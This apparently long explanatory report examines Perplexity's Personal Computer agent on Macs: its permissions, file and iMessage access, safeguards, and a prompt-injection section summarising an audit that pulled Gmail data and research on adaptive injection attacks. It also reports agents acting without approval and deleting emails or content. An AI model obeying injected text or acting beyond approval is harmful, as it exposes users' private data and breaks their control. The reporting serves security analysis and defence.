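So much memory is necessary because of the size of the local models. Users could choose Google's fairly small Gemma E4B, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, or a version of that Qwen model that Perplexity had trained further and recommended. The Qwen model has 35 billion parameters. At half a byte each, a common level of compression for models on personal computers, they take up 17.5 gigabytes, in addition to the memory that macOS and any open apps use. Only about 3 billion of the parameters are active at each step, which makes the model faster but doesn't reduce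 the memory it needs.

The $599 Mac mini sold in April has 16 gigabytes of memory, which is below the September minimum. Customers who bought one for Personal Computer can keep using the cloud version, but they need a new computer to run sensitive steps locally.

Reporters asked whether customers would object to a Chinese model on their machines. Staff answered that a model on the user's own Mac does not send data to another country. This addresses the concern about where data goes but doesn't show that the model is free of biases or hidden flaws from its training, although staff added that Perplexity can evaluate the models itself because their developers publish them.

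The orchestrator remains in the cloud, so a hybrid task needs an internet connection and its planning uses credits, but steps that run on the Mac are free. Sensitive data stays on the Mac only if the filter recognises it and the user chooses to keep it there, although Nuñez wrote that it "never leaves the device". Company administrators can set one policy for everyone and inspect a record of what has left each machine.

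### The fully local mode

On 20 October, Perplexity moved planning to the Mac as well. Hall (2026), in *Perplexity’s Computer can now run entirely on your Mac, even offline*, reports that planning, reasoning and file processing can all run on the device, and that files go to the cloud only if the user approves. The agent can work with apps such as Notes, Messages, Mail and Numbers.

A Hybrid Compute task starts in the cloud and sends work to the Mac, while a fully local task starts on the Mac and sends work to the cloud if the user agrees. Perplexity had introduced the fully local approach in late August for the DGX Spark, a small Nvidia computer for AI work.

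*Perplexity Computer's Local-First Approach to Agents* (Voorhees, 2026) lists web browsing and online apps among the tasks that still need the cloud. Of the tasks on the to-do list, the agent could therefore update the budget offline. It could also draft the reply to Priya offline, but not send it until the Mac was online again. Finding the cheapest monitor would require both a connection and the user's permission to use the cloud. That permission should be easy to give, because the search doesn't require anything from the user's files.

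The mode is available to Pro, Max and Enterprise subscribers. Perplexity recommends at least 36 gigabytes of memory, more than it does for Hybrid Compute. The local model is either Qwen 3.6 or PPLX Pro, Perplexity's own version of Qwen. Buyers who wanted a Mac mini for this work had fewer models to choose from, because Apple had stopped selling those with 32 and 64 gigabytes by 5 May, during a memory shortage, according to MacRumors.

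The fully local mode is more private than Hybrid Compute but somewhat less capable. In Hybrid Compute, the small model has to complete one step that a much stronger model has planned. In the fully local mode, it also has to make the plan, including deciding whether to guess or ask. In September, Staff had argued that tasks like the lawyer's brief "aren't possible in a fully local or a fully cloud setup", because they need both privacy and the intelligence of the best models. Perplexity released the fully local mode seven weeks later. The release is consistent with that argument if people use the local mode for simpler jobs, such as sorting private files or summarising a contract, and keep the hybrid mode for work that also needs research.

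Users can check whether a task is fully local by turning off Wi-Fi and unplugging any network cable before starting it. If the agent still finishes the task, the model and the plan were both on the Mac.

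## What it could read and change: folders, iMessage and other apps

Perplexity's agents could read and write files in folders the user had connected, operate Mac apps, use connectors to online services, and browse websites in Comet. They could do many tasks in more than one of these ways. For example, an agent could send an email through Apple's Mail app, the Gmail connector or Gmail's website, and each method required a different permission.

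| Route | Permission | What the agent can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Folders | The user connects the folder in Perplexity's app, and macOS asks for consent in certain places | The files in that folder |
| Mac apps | Accessibility, and for some actions probably Automation | Most of what the app shows its user |
| Connectors | The user signs in to the service and accepts its list of permissions | The user's account with that service |
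| Comet | The user has Comet and is signed in to the website | Almost any page the user could open |

### Folders and the macOS permissions for files

Perplexity promised in its launch post, which Dataconomy reproduces, that Personal Computer "securely connects to any folder to search, read, and write files locally." Users choose the folders during setup, according to heise.

macOS makes its own check in the places where people keep most of their files. As Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS* explains, an app needs the user's consent before it can access files in Documents, Downloads, Desktop, iCloud Drive or on network drives. A dialog appears the first time, and the user can change the answer later in the Files & Folders settings, which Apple's *Control access to files and folders on Mac* describes. A folder that someone has created elsewhere, for example directly in their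 home folder, isn't on Apple's list. There, the main limit is the one in Perplexity's own app.

Full Disk Access is much broader. Apple's *Change Privacy & Security settings on Mac* defines it as access to all files on the computer, including Mail, Messages and Safari data and Time Machine backups. An app can't get it through a dialog, so the user has to turn it on in the settings. It also overrides the switches for individual folders. The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* (2026), a series of articles on a Mac site, describes a test in which an app with Full Disk Access could read Documents even though its switch for Documents was off.

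These controls are coarser than the choice Perplexity offers. A user can connect only a folder named "Taxes" inside Documents, but the macOS permission covers all of Documents. If the app has that permission, only Perplexity's software keeps the agent out of the other folders there. macOS also checks for permission when an app lists or reads files, but not when it writes them. The Eclectic Light Company found that an app without consent could save a file to Downloads but could not see what else was there.

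Withdrawing access can be harder than granting it. When a user selects a folder in the standard macOS Open window, the system treats the selection as permission, without showing a permission prompt. The Eclectic Light Company's *Why you can't trust Privacy & Security* (2026) shows the effect with a small test app. The user turned off the app's access to Documents, then selected Documents in the Open window. The app could then read the folder, although the settings still showed its access as off. Ending that access required a Terminal command and a restart.

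Perplexity may well use the same window when people connect a folder, since that is the usual way to choose one on a Mac. Disconnecting a folder in Perplexity's app is therefore a safer way to remove the agent's access than relying on the macOS switch alone. The Eclectic Light Company could not find a switch for iCloud Drive.

Access can also end too soon. A developer complains in *Privacy & Security Settings Don't Show Intent-Based Access* that macOS keeps asking for permissions that apps already have, and that saved access to folders often breaks. This is a nuisance for someone at the keyboard, but when an agent is working overnight on a Mac mini, an unanswered dialog can stop the whole job.

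### Sorting a Downloads folder

One task Perplexity advertised in April was sorting a cluttered Downloads folder into project folders and giving the files sensible names, according to iClarified. The eight files below are invented examples.

| File | What it is |
|---|---|
| Lumen invoice March.pdf | A supplier's bill |
| Lumen invoice April.pdf | The next month's bill |
| boarding-pass.pdf | A pass for a flight next week |
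| PrinterSetup.dmg | An installer that the user has already run |
| Hartley contract.docx | The final contract, downloaded on 2 April |
| Hartley contract (1).docx | An earlier draft, downloaded on 14 April to check a clause |
| IMG_4471.pdf | A scan of the signed last page of the final contract |
| rates.csv | A price list that a script opens from this exact place every Monday |

The agent first requests a list of the files, with their sizes and dates, from the Mac app. If Perplexity doesn't yet have permission to access Downloads, macOS shows its permission dialog at this point. The agent can sort the two invoices, the boarding pass and the installer from their names alone.

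The agent has to open three other files. It compares the two contracts to find out how they differ, and it recognises the text in the scan, which is only a picture of a page. In April this meant sending their contents to a model on a server.

Next, the agent proposes categories, such as Finance, Travel, Installers and Hartley. If the user already has project folders in Documents, the agent should use those, but it must first list the contents of Documents too, and macOS requires separate consent for each protected folder. Finally, the agent creates any missing folders, renames the files and moves them. Renaming or moving a file doesn't change its contents, which makes the job look safer than it is.

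#### Two versions of one contract

The user downloaded the old draft last, so the sensible rule of treating the newest file as current and archiving the other would archive the wrong one. Someone who later opened the Hartley folder to send the client "the contract" would send the draft.

Browsers add "(1)" when a file with the same name already exists, so removing it to tidy the names would give both contracts the same name. Depending on how the software handles the clash, it may refuse the change, add a new number or replace one file with the other.

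#### A scan with a meaningless name

An agent that looks only at names and file types would probably put IMG_4471.pdf in a folder called Scans, which would separate the signatures from their contract.

The scan may also show which contract is final. If the signed page has a clause that appears only in the 2 April version, the parties signed that version. The agent can discover this only by comparing the three files. A system that gives each file to a different subagent could easily miss the connection, even if every subagent read its file correctly.

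#### A file that another program needs

The price list is the hardest case because neither its name nor its contents show that a script depends on it. The agent would reasonably move it to Finance. The script would then fail to find the file on Monday, and by then the user might not connect the failure to the tidied folder.

The agent could look for scripts that mention "rates.csv", but only in places it can read. Telling it which files must stay where they are is easier. Asking for a list of old and new names before the agent moves anything also helps. Checking that list takes a minute for eight files, but few people would read it carefully for 800, so it is better to ask the agent to move the obvious files and list only the doubtful ones, with a reason for each.

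### Reading and editing documents

Perplexity also suggested comparing a document on the Mac with information on the web. The agent only has to read the document to do this, so a mistake produces a bad answer but leaves the file unchanged.

Editing is riskier, and the agent can do it in two ways. It can change the file directly, which is quick and works well for plain text and simple tables but may damage the formatting, comments or formulas in a complicated Word document or spreadsheet. It can also make the changes in the document's own app, as a person would. This preserves more of the document, but it is slower and requires permission to control apps as well as access to the file.

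Both methods can go wrong if the user is working on the same document. For example, if the agent saves changes to a spreadsheet while the user has the old version open with unsaved changes, one set of changes may overwrite the other.

A good way to limit access to documents is to copy the relevant files into a new folder and connect only that folder. Someone who wants help with a single lease, for example, doesn't need to connect the whole Documents folder.

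### Operating Mac apps

The agent needs the accessibility permission to operate other apps. Apple warns that an app with this permission can also access the user's contacts, calendar and other information, and advises users to grant it only to apps they know and trust.

A separate permission called Automation lets apps "access and control other apps," according to Apple. Software often does this with AppleScript, Apple's language for sending commands to apps. A script can tell Calendar to create an event without having to find the right button. This is more reliable than clicking, but it works only in apps that support it. Perplexity has not explained how much Personal Computer relies on each method.

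Perplexity's older Mac app used small add-on programs to control other apps. In a help article, Perplexity told users to install a helper and then type a command to add programs for Notes, Calendar or AppleScript. Outside developers made these programs, and neither Perplexity nor Apple vouched for them. Personal Computer made app control available to people who would not have attempted that setup.

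Castellano lists Mail, Finder, Slack, Messages and Notes among the apps the agent can operate, and MacRumors reported that the agent can work across any Mac app. An agent that operates an app can generally reach whatever the user can reach in it. If Mail contains a personal account and a work account, the agent may see both, even if the user has connected only the personal one to Perplexity.

Finder is an even more striking case because its purpose is to show and move files. An agent that can operate Finder might be able to open a folder that the user never connected. Apple gives roughly this reason for requiring permission for accessibility and automation, which could otherwise get around the system's other protections. Perplexity's software may stop its agents from opening unconnected folders this way, but Castellano's article doesn't mention such a limit.

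Screen control tends to fail for ordinary reasons. An update moves a button, or a pop-up covers the window. If the user clicks somewhere else while the agent is typing, the text can end up in the wrong place. Some apps draw their own controls without labels that other software can read, so the agent may have to work from a screenshot, which requires the screen recording permission.

### Connectors and their limits

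A connector avoids most of these problems, because the agent sends its request directly to the online service. HotHardware reported more than 400 connectors in May. The user signs in to the service once and accepts the permissions it lists. macOS is not involved, so turning off Perplexity's access in the Mac's settings does not disconnect a Gmail account.

Morales writes in *Connecting Perplexity with Gmail and Google Calendar* that the connector needs permission to read, compose and send emails. It also requests permission to view and download the user's contacts, including their organisation's directory, and to edit events on all of the user's calendars.

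Despite that last permission, the connector can search only one primary calendar. If a user keeps work meetings there and family appointments in a second calendar, an agent using the connector to offer a client a free hour on Thursday could pick the hour of a child's dental appointment. An agent operating Apple's Calendar app could avoid this mistake, because the app can show both calendars side by side. The user sees only the finished email and may not know which method the agent used.

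Perplexity limits its Slack connector to channels and messages that the user can already access. An employee's agent can therefore reach private channels the employee belongs to, but not other people's.

Only the person who connected a Google account can search its calendar, but Morales notes that if they do so in a shared Perplexity conversation, everyone with access to that conversation can see the answer. A company's administrator can turn off the Google connector for everyone there, and tasks that depend on it will then fail.

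### Was Comet required?

heise inferred from one of Perplexity's sentences that customers apparently needed Comet as well as the Mac app. The sentence was: "Use Comet with Personal Computer to unlock browsing, research, and web automation." It describes what users gain by adding Comet, and does not make the browser a condition for anything else.

Other accounts support this narrower reading. MacRumors wrote that Personal Computer could operate web-based tools without connectors "when paired with the Comet browser". In the statement MacTech published, Perplexity listed control of Comet alongside the use of local files and native apps. Users therefore needed Comet when the agent had to operate a website that had no connector, such as a supplier's order form, but not to sort a folder or reply to someone in Messages.

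Castellano calls Comet the "built-in browser," which may mean that by June users no longer had to set up the two programs separately. The same tasks still depend on the browser. Ordinary web searches can run on Perplexity's servers.

In Comet, the agent's access usually comes from the user's own login. If the user is signed in to a shop, the agent can see past orders and perhaps place a new one. This makes Comet the most flexible route to online services, but it can fail when a website changes its layout, logs the user out or asks visitors to prove that they are human. A connector is usually the better choice where one exists and can do the job.

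### What Perplexity promised for iMessage

iMessage is Apple's service for sending encrypted messages between Apple devices. Apple's Messages app handles those as well as ordinary text messages, including ones from Android phones. Perplexity named iMessage in its launch post and Messages in its help article, so the agent can probably reach both kinds of conversation.

Perplexity wrote in its launch post that Personal Computer "can access and work across iMessage, Apple Mail, Calendar and other native Mac apps." That plainly includes reading messages. The post is less explicit about sending them, but heise lists replies to incoming messages and emails among Perplexity's own examples. The to-do list in Perplexity's advertising also implies sending, since an item like "tell Sam I'll be late" isn't done until the message has gone out. Perplexity therefore promised that the agent could read and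 reply to messages, which means it must also be able to draft them, but did not specifically promise that it could search years of old conversations.

Perplexity did not explain how the app obtains the messages. The two likely methods give the agent very different amounts of access.

The agent could operate the Messages app through the accessibility permission. It would open a conversation, read the visible text and scroll up for more. This is slow, and opening a conversation marks new messages as read. If the user has read receipts on, the sender will think the user has seen a message that only the agent has read.

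The other method is to read the database where the Mac stores its messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who you talk to* points out that this database is on the local disk, where an app with the right permissions can read it without Apple's help. The agent could then search the entire stored history in seconds.

Two competing products show that the second method needs Full Disk Access. Anthropic's plugin for its Claude models reads the database directly and sends replies through AppleScript, and users must turn on Full Disk Access for it. OpenAI's Messages plugin for ChatGPT, released in August 2026, also needs Full Disk Access, as MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Read and Send iMessages on Mac* (2026) reported.

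There is less evidence about Personal Computer. Castellano writes that the agent can "operate" Messages, which suggests that it uses the app, and heise mentions only the accessibility permission. Users can learn more from the Full Disk Access list in their Mac's settings. If Perplexity's switch is off, the agent should not be able to read the Messages database directly and probably has to go through the app. If it is on, the agent could read the stored messages and much other data on the Mac.

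A user can connect a single folder of documents, but macOS can't limit either permission to one conversation, so an agent that can read messages from a plumber can also read those from a spouse. Apple may be making Full Disk Access more precise. The Eclectic Light Company's *TCC* noted a new approach to it in a November 2026 test version of macOS 27.3, and asked whether it really gives users finer control.

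### The other people in the conversation

The owner of the Mac decides whether an agent may read a conversation, but other people wrote much of it. In a group chat with twelve members, one person who allows access exposes the other eleven members' messages, including those sent years before the product existed.

ChatGPT's Messages plugin prompted a debate about this in August, and most of the arguments also apply to Personal Computer. Paul Walsh, a security expert, told Sataua (2026), in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts*, that the people he wrote to would never learn that he had let a third party into the app. He compared the plugin to spyware. Dave Richardson of the mobile security company Lookout thought that word "a little too strong", because spyware works without the user's permission and the plugin is off until the user allows it. But he agreed that the plugin adds significant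 risk to a channel people had considered secure.

Richardson is right about the person who installs the software, who has agreed to it and can change their mind. But the distinction doesn't help that person's friends, who were never asked to agree.

iMessage encrypts messages as they travel between devices so that the companies in between can't read them. But the recipient's Mac has to turn them back into readable text, and an agent on that Mac can then read them too.

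Recipients could already pass messages on by taking a screenshot or pasting the text into a chatbot. Walsh accepts that this also breaks the sender's trust, but sees a difference between sharing a message and letting a third party inside the conversation. In practice, a person who takes a screenshot has usually chosen one message, while an agent asked when Priya's train arrives may read three weeks of conversation to find the answer, including things Priya would not have wanted anyone else to see.

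This is somewhat less worrying because OpenAI told Sataua that ChatGPT reads messages only when a request calls for them and stores its conversations on the Mac by default. Castellano's article about Personal Computer contains no similar commitments for Messages, and in April a model on a server had to read any text the agent used.

The law firm Holland & Hart warns that an AI's access to devices and accounts may affect whether a conversation between a lawyer and a client counts as confidential, and it advises lawyers to discuss that access with their clients. It also recommends that lawyers use only their firm's devices to communicate with clients, keep approval on for each message and avoid texting about highly sensitive matters. Other users can at least name the conversation they want the agent to read, and leave Messages out of tasks that don't need it.

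## What the sandbox, approvals, activity log and undo protect against

Perplexity promised several safeguards to go with this much access. It wanted Personal Computer to feel like "a team you manage, not a rogue employee", as Engadget quotes the company. Its case has four premises:

- The agent creates files in a secure sandbox.
- Sensitive actions need the user's approval.
- The software records every action.
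- The user can reverse what the agent has done.

Perplexity also announced a "kill switch" in March. If these safeguards all work, the user can prevent, interrupt or repair a mistake, and it is reasonable to let an agent work on a Mac full of private files.

| Safeguard | What it is | Harm it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | An isolated computing environment | Faulty files or programs that damage the rest of the computer |
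| Approval | A pause in which the user allows or refuses an action | Actions the user would have refused |
| Activity log | A record the user can inspect afterwards | Damage that nobody could otherwise trace |
| Undo | A way to restore the earlier state | Damage that would otherwise last |
| Stop control | A way to halt the agent at once | A mistake that is still under way |

These safeguards protect mostly against unwanted changes and much less against an agent reading something private, because reading changes nothing and may not count as a sensitive action.

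### A sandbox for new files

Agents often write small programs for tasks such as merging twelve spreadsheets into one. If a bug makes such a program delete everything around it, a sandbox limits the loss to the sandbox's own contents. Perplexity, as quoted by MacTech, describes a sandbox in the cloud, so a faulty program there can't directly damage the Mac. This is good protection when the agent makes a report or slide deck from scratch.

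Many of Perplexity's example tasks involve existing files. To sort a Downloads folder, the agent has to rename and move files on the user's disk. A sandbox on a server doesn't stop it from archiving the wrong contract or saving one file over another.

The agent could instead copy a file into the sandbox, edit the copy and replace the original only after the user accepts the result. That would protect the office budget well, but it would put the whole spreadsheet on a server. Perplexity promised at launch that files are created in a sandbox, which doesn't commit it to working on copies of existing files.

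A sandbox with an internet connection can also send data out. In its notes of 27 March, Perplexity announced that company administrators can control internet access in Computer's sandboxes, but it announced no equivalent for individual subscribers.

Perplexity introduced a sandbox system, SPACE, in July. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that it runs work in tiny virtual machines, which are simulated computers, and can save their memory and files as often as every minute. SPACE keeps these saved states for up to a week, so an agent can resume a task where it stopped. They cover the sandbox but not the Documents folder on a Mac. SPACE stores passwords and keys outside the sandbox, so an agent never sees a Gmail password and can't leak it. The agent can still send a bad email from an account it has permission to use.

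The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted by MIT, has the entry "None found" for sandboxing in Comet, Perplexity's browser. That records a lack of public documentation and doesn't prove that Comet has no sandbox. Even if Comet has one, a sandbox around the browser would not protect the online accounts the user is signed in to, where an agent in Comet can do most of its damage.

### Which actions need approval

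The reports from March differ on how often the agent would ask for approval. OODA Loop's *Perplexity pitches a more secure OpenClaw* said that the user confirms all actions. Perplexity promised in its notes that approval would be required for "every sensitive action", which is more plausible, since an agent that asked about every step would need at least 800 approvals to sort 800 files.

The narrower promise depends on what counts as "sensitive", which the launch coverage doesn't define. Sending an email or paying a bill presumably counts. Moving a price list from Downloads to a Finance folder looks harmless, but in the earlier example it breaks a script that runs every Monday. A general list of dangerous actions wouldn't include that move, because the danger comes from how a particular person has set up their computer.

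OpenAI's documentation for Codex, a rival agent, is more specific than Perplexity's about access to apps. Codex asks before using an app, separately from the macOS permissions. Users can choose "Always allow" and later remove the app from that list. A user could therefore let Codex use Numbers but not Messages. OpenAI says only that Codex "may also ask" before taking sensitive or disruptive actions within an app, which is no clearer than Perplexity's wording.

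For approvals to work, users also have to read the requests. If the agent asks about every action and only one in 100 is wrong, the user will probably stop reading them. Fewer and more specific requests work better. Unlike "Send message?", the request "Send 'Budget 2026' to Hannah Price?" gives the user a chance to notice that the software misheard "Anna".

The software that carries out the action also has to enforce approval, because a model can fail to follow an instruction to ask for it. Meta confirmed in March that one of its in-house agents had posted advice in an internal forum without an employee's approval, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026).

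Perplexity has since added controls that address part of this criticism. The plan previews added in May let the user reject an approach in advance, but only for long or expensive tasks, so they don't cover a short, cheap task such as sending a message, even if it goes to the wrong person.

The "Always ask" setting of 24 August is better because it lets users decide for themselves what is sensitive, at least in online services. According to Releasebot's copy of the notes, users can apply it to a connector's tools so that Perplexity pauses before using them. The user can then approve one action, allow the tool for the rest of the conversation, or refuse. The notes don't extend the setting to Mac apps, so an email might wait for approval if the agent uses the Gmail connector but not if it uses Apple's Mail app.

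Repeated tasks inherit an approval given for the whole conversation. A user who gives that approval so that a Monday sales summary can go to Slack has also approved every later summary, including any that quotes a confidential figure.

### What the activity log is good for

The log is most useful when something has gone wrong and nobody knows why. If the Monday script fails, the user can search the log for "rates.csv" and find where the agent put it. But they have to suspect the agent first, and by then several days may have passed.

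The activity log's usefulness depends on how detailed it is. A list of every old and new location is enough to put moved files back, but an entry such as "Organised Downloads" is almost useless. To reveal privacy problems, the log would also have to include what the agent read. Gadget Hacks describes a full, reviewable record of every session, but a record of changes alone could fit that description and still not show whether the agent had opened a conversation with the user's doctor.

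On 4 May, Perplexity added a more useful record of file edits. When Computer changes a file, the conversation shows which lines it added and removed. The user sees this before continuing with the task and can copy back anything the agent deleted. The record works best for text, because changing one spreadsheet cell can alter totals on another page, and moving a file changes no lines.

By August, Perplexity had also released Numbat, a free tool that companies' security teams can use to watch coding agents on employees' computers. Numbat can reconstruct what an agent did and block risky actions, such as opening a sensitive file, before they run. An ordinary Personal Computer subscriber has no security team to write the rules for what to block.

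### What "reversible" means

An action is fully reversible only if the user can undo all its effects, including those on other people. By that standard, Perplexity's promise of reversibility holds for only some of the company's own example tasks.

| Action | Can the user reverse it? | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Rename or move a file | Yes, with the old name and location | Anything that failed in the meantime |
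| Edit a document | Yes, if an earlier version exists | A conflict with edits the user made later |
| Replace or delete a file | Only from the Trash, a backup or another copy | The loss of any work since that copy |
| Send a message | Only briefly, if the service allows it | Whatever the recipient has read |
| Read a private conversation | No | Text that has already reached a server |

heise wrote that it remained to be seen how undoing actions would work in practice. Perplexity's promise, as the press reported it, leaves open whether the user gets an undo button, how long it works, or whether the agent simply tries to reverse its own steps when asked. If the agent has renamed 300 files and kept no list of the old names, asking it to put them back could produce 300 more guesses.

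A sensible version of the promise would combine undo with approval, so that the agent goes ahead with anything the user can easily reverse and asks before doing anything else. Perplexity may have meant something like this, but it works only if "sensitive" covers everything that is hard to reverse. Even then, the agent would move the price list without asking because the user can move it back, but moving it back wouldn't undo the delay to Monday's script.

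In *Nvidia, Startups Race to Make OpenClaw Safer to Use*, Palazzolo reports that OpenClaw started mass-deleting emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta. This 2026 case shows what can go wrong, although it didn't involve Personal Computer or a folder of files. Many email services keep deleted messages for a few weeks, so an owner who notices the deletion quickly has a fair chance of recovering them.

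The other case, reported by Perplexity customer John Gordon, appears in *Perplexity Personal Computer* (2026), a blog post that collects reactions to the product. Gordon believed that Perplexity's AI support agent had mistaken a complaint for a request and removed all of Gordon's content. An automated restore followed, but Gordon wrote that it "doesn't actually work that well". Gordon was guessing at the cause, and the support agent is a different system from Personal Computer.

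It is therefore better not to rely on Perplexity's undo alone. A Time Machine backup made just before a large job lets the user recover from most mistakes with files. If Perplexity's app has Full Disk Access, it can also reach Time Machine backups, so the user should unplug the backup disk before the agent starts.

### Did the kill switch ship?

TechRadar's *'AI is the Computer'* reported that Perplexity had promised in March a kill switch that would shut the agent down immediately if it went rogue. Gadget Hacks later listed the kill switch among the product's safeguards. Perplexity's notes of 17 April describe controls for stopping or redirecting a subagent but don't mention a kill switch.

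Those controls are much weaker than a real kill switch. A user who stops the subagent sending emails can't be sure the orchestrator won't assign the job to another. A real kill switch would halt the orchestrator and every subagent, and keep scheduled tasks from starting. The April app may have had such a control under another name, but the notes don't describe it.

A user who needs to stop the work quickly can quit the Perplexity app or disconnect the Mac from the internet. In April, either step should have cut off the cloud models' access to local files and apps. Work running through a connector on Perplexity's servers might still have continued, and a user who disconnects the Mac needs another device to check whether it has stopped.

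A stop control works only if somebody is there to press it, so it is a reasonable safeguard when a person is watching a folder change on the screen but a poor one when an agent works on a Mac mini overnight.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection differs from the accidental mistakes described so far because someone else causes the agent's mistake on purpose. It is text in a message, file or web page that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction from its user. A model receives both the user's request and the material it reads as text, so it can't always tell whose instructions to follow.

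Personal Computer can read what strangers write, access private files, and send messages or use websites. Together, these abilities could let a stranger's text cause the agent to reveal private information or act against its owner. In a chatbot that only answers questions, such text would usually just lead to a bad answer. Access to Messages and Mail increases the risk because anyone who knows the user's phone number or email address can put text where the agent may read it.

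Krebs on Security (2026) describes an attack that began with a prompt injection against an AI coding assistant and put an unauthorised copy of OpenClaw, with full system access, on thousands of systems. Perplexity's own products have had weaknesses too. Before launching its Comet browser, the company hired the security firm Trail of Bits to test it. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes how the firm showed that an attacker could get private information out of a user's Gmail account. Perplexity deserves credit for commissioning the audit, and it published a response and a research paper.

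#### Perplexity's defences

Perplexity uses several layers of protection in its browser agents. A model called BrowseSafe scans raw content before the agent can use it, tools have limited permissions by default, and the user confirms sensitive actions, according to TechDefused's *Perplexity launches BrowseSafe benchmark for safer AI browsing*. The scan is supposed to work even when the user isn't paying attention.

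The most informative recent test of that layer is *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Perplexity itself and researchers at Purdue and Rutgers. It introduces a collection of 38,675 pairs of web pages, each with one page containing an injection and a copy without it, so a detector can't score well just by learning which topics or layouts tend to appear with attacks. In 32,187 of the pairs, the injection came from a live website that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026.

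The researchers trained a small detector on part of the collection and tested it on 9,175 other pairs. It wrongly flagged between 1.35% and 7.4% of the clean pages, depending on the format it read them in. GPT-6 Astra, the best general model at this job, wrongly flagged about 14% to 15%. The small detector also costs only about 18 cents per thousand pages, which is cheap enough to scan every page.

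Those figures probably overstate the detector's performance somewhat. The collection includes a live attack only if an existing filter or a list of suspicious phrases flagged the page and AI models then agreed that it contained an injection, so attacks that fooled them all are missing. The researchers class only 398 of the 38,675 injections as stealthy in style.

Models also sometimes follow attacks that they can recognise. The researchers gave fifteen models ordinary tasks on the attacked pages and separately asked the same models whether the pages contained injections. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it flagged the page as an attack when asked. The task instructions told the models not to pause for confirmation, and even partial compliance counted as following an injection. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often users with approvals switched on would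 be harmed, but it suggests that an agent needs safeguards beyond its own judgement.

#### What happens when the attacker keeps trying

A real attacker can revise an attack that fails. Chen and colleagues simulated this by having other AI models rewrite the injection after every failure, with up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks. They ran the test on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small, inexpensive model, with and without the detector.

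| Result | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack succeeds | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| Attack succeeds within 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| Attack succeeds within 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% |
| Agent completes its task on a clean page | 97.85% | 91.21% |

The detector blocked 94.53% of the pages with the original injections, but it mostly delayed a persistent attacker rather than stopping one. It also blocked 6.93% of the clean pages, so an agent that reads forty ordinary pages for a price comparison would lose about three of them.

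Which row matters most depends on who is attacking. For most people who ask an agent to compare monitors, any attack will be text written for whatever agent reads it, so the low figures in the first row are the better guide. The third row better fits a journalist or a company's finance director, whom an attacker might single out and spend days on. Even then, the simulation favors the attacker, who could see how the agent responded to each failed attempt.

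Stronger models resisted attacks better without any detector, but they still needed one. The revised attacks succeeded on 65% of tasks against GPT-5.5, which Perplexity made its default orchestrator in May. They succeeded on about 29% of the tasks in which the attacker wanted the agent to change something rather than give a false answer. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5 were 31% and 8%.

Users may not notice a successful attack. In the test with the detector, attacks tricked the agent into changing something 194 times, and in 182 of those cases the agent also finished the user's task. The user would have seen a completed task and had little reason to open the activity log.

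All of these tests used web pages and left out Perplexity's other layers, so they don't give a failure rate for Personal Computer. They do show that scanning isn't enough on its own. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) calls even minimal failure rates unacceptable for agents with access to email, banking and company software. That standard is about right for payments or messages to a client, but it is too strict as a general rule, because people accept imperfect spam filters on the same accounts.

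#### Limits outside the model

Many security researchers prefer to limit what a deceived agent can do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted part and enforce the rules in the software around it. It examines eleven real attacks on agents and explains how such rules could have prevented them.

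In Personal Computer, a rule of this kind might prevent any task that has read a stranger's web page from opening Messages. Users can approximate this by researching monitors in the cloud-based Computer, with no access to the Mac, and then starting a new task that uses only the chosen price and the budget file. This takes an extra minute and keeps the strangers' text away from the private figures, as long as the user copies over only the price.

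### From "malware" to local access

Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, had used some of these risks to sell the cloud version. On the day Computer launched in February, he compared tools like OpenClaw to malware because they run on a local machine with broad access to files, passwords and settings, and can easily damage or expose data. Goldman (2026) reports in *After months of quiet, Perplexity’s CEO steps into the OpenClaw moment* that Srinivas called Perplexity's approach safer because the work took place remotely in a locked-down environment. Two weeks later, the company announced a product with access to local files and apps, which it began selling in April.

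The best defence of this change is that Srinivas was objecting only to uncontrolled local access. According to Slashdot's *Perplexity's 'Personal Computer' Lets AI Agents Access Your Local Files*, he said in March that the heavy processing would stay on secure servers, that sensitive actions would need approval, and that there would be activity logs and a kill switch. Users also choose which folders to connect, and they don't have to manage the technical setup that leads many people to give OpenClaw more access than it needs.

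Independent research gives this defence some support. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, tested four widely used agents similar to OpenClaw. They found that established techniques from operating systems could reduce many of the agents' weaknesses, but that some of their abilities remained insecure by design. A company that applied those techniques carefully could make a local agent much safer than those Srinivas criticised.

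The defence doesn't explain how the April product avoided the dangers Srinivas had named. An agent can damage a file on the Mac whether its model runs locally or in a data centre. The accessibility permission lets the agent work in almost any app, and in April the agent had to send private text to a server before it could use that text. Andrew Orr, whose comment appears in *Perplexity Personal Computer*, objected at the time that the setup "still asks users to trust an always-on agent with broad access."

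Perplexity pitched itself at its March conference as a more secure alternative to OpenClaw, Axios reported. It could support that claim by publishing the list of actions that require approval, saying whether the app or the model enforces that requirement, and commissioning an audit of Personal Computer like the one Trail of Bits did for Comet.

This question matters more in the fully local mode, which Perplexity's November notes describe as putting "the model, harness, and execution on-device". The harness is the software that runs the model's actions. This setup keeps private text off the company's servers, but it also lets programs the agent writes run on the same machine as the user's files, without the remote environment that Srinivas had praised in February. Safety then depends on whatever isolation the Mac app provides, and the notes don't describe any.

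## How well it worked, and how it compared with similar products

Reviewers who tried Perplexity's cloud agent in 2026 generally found it fast and useful for research. There is much less evidence about the abilities added in April, such as sorting files on a Mac or replying to messages.

The most useful evidence would be a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with fixed marking rules, because it produces a success rate that people can compare across products. A signed review is less systematic, since most reviewers try each task only once, but it can include costs and failures. The company's demonstrations, such as the to-do list and the Downloads folder, prove at most that the agent can do a task, because Perplexity chose the tasks and had no reason to advertise failed attempts.

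### Hands-on reviews

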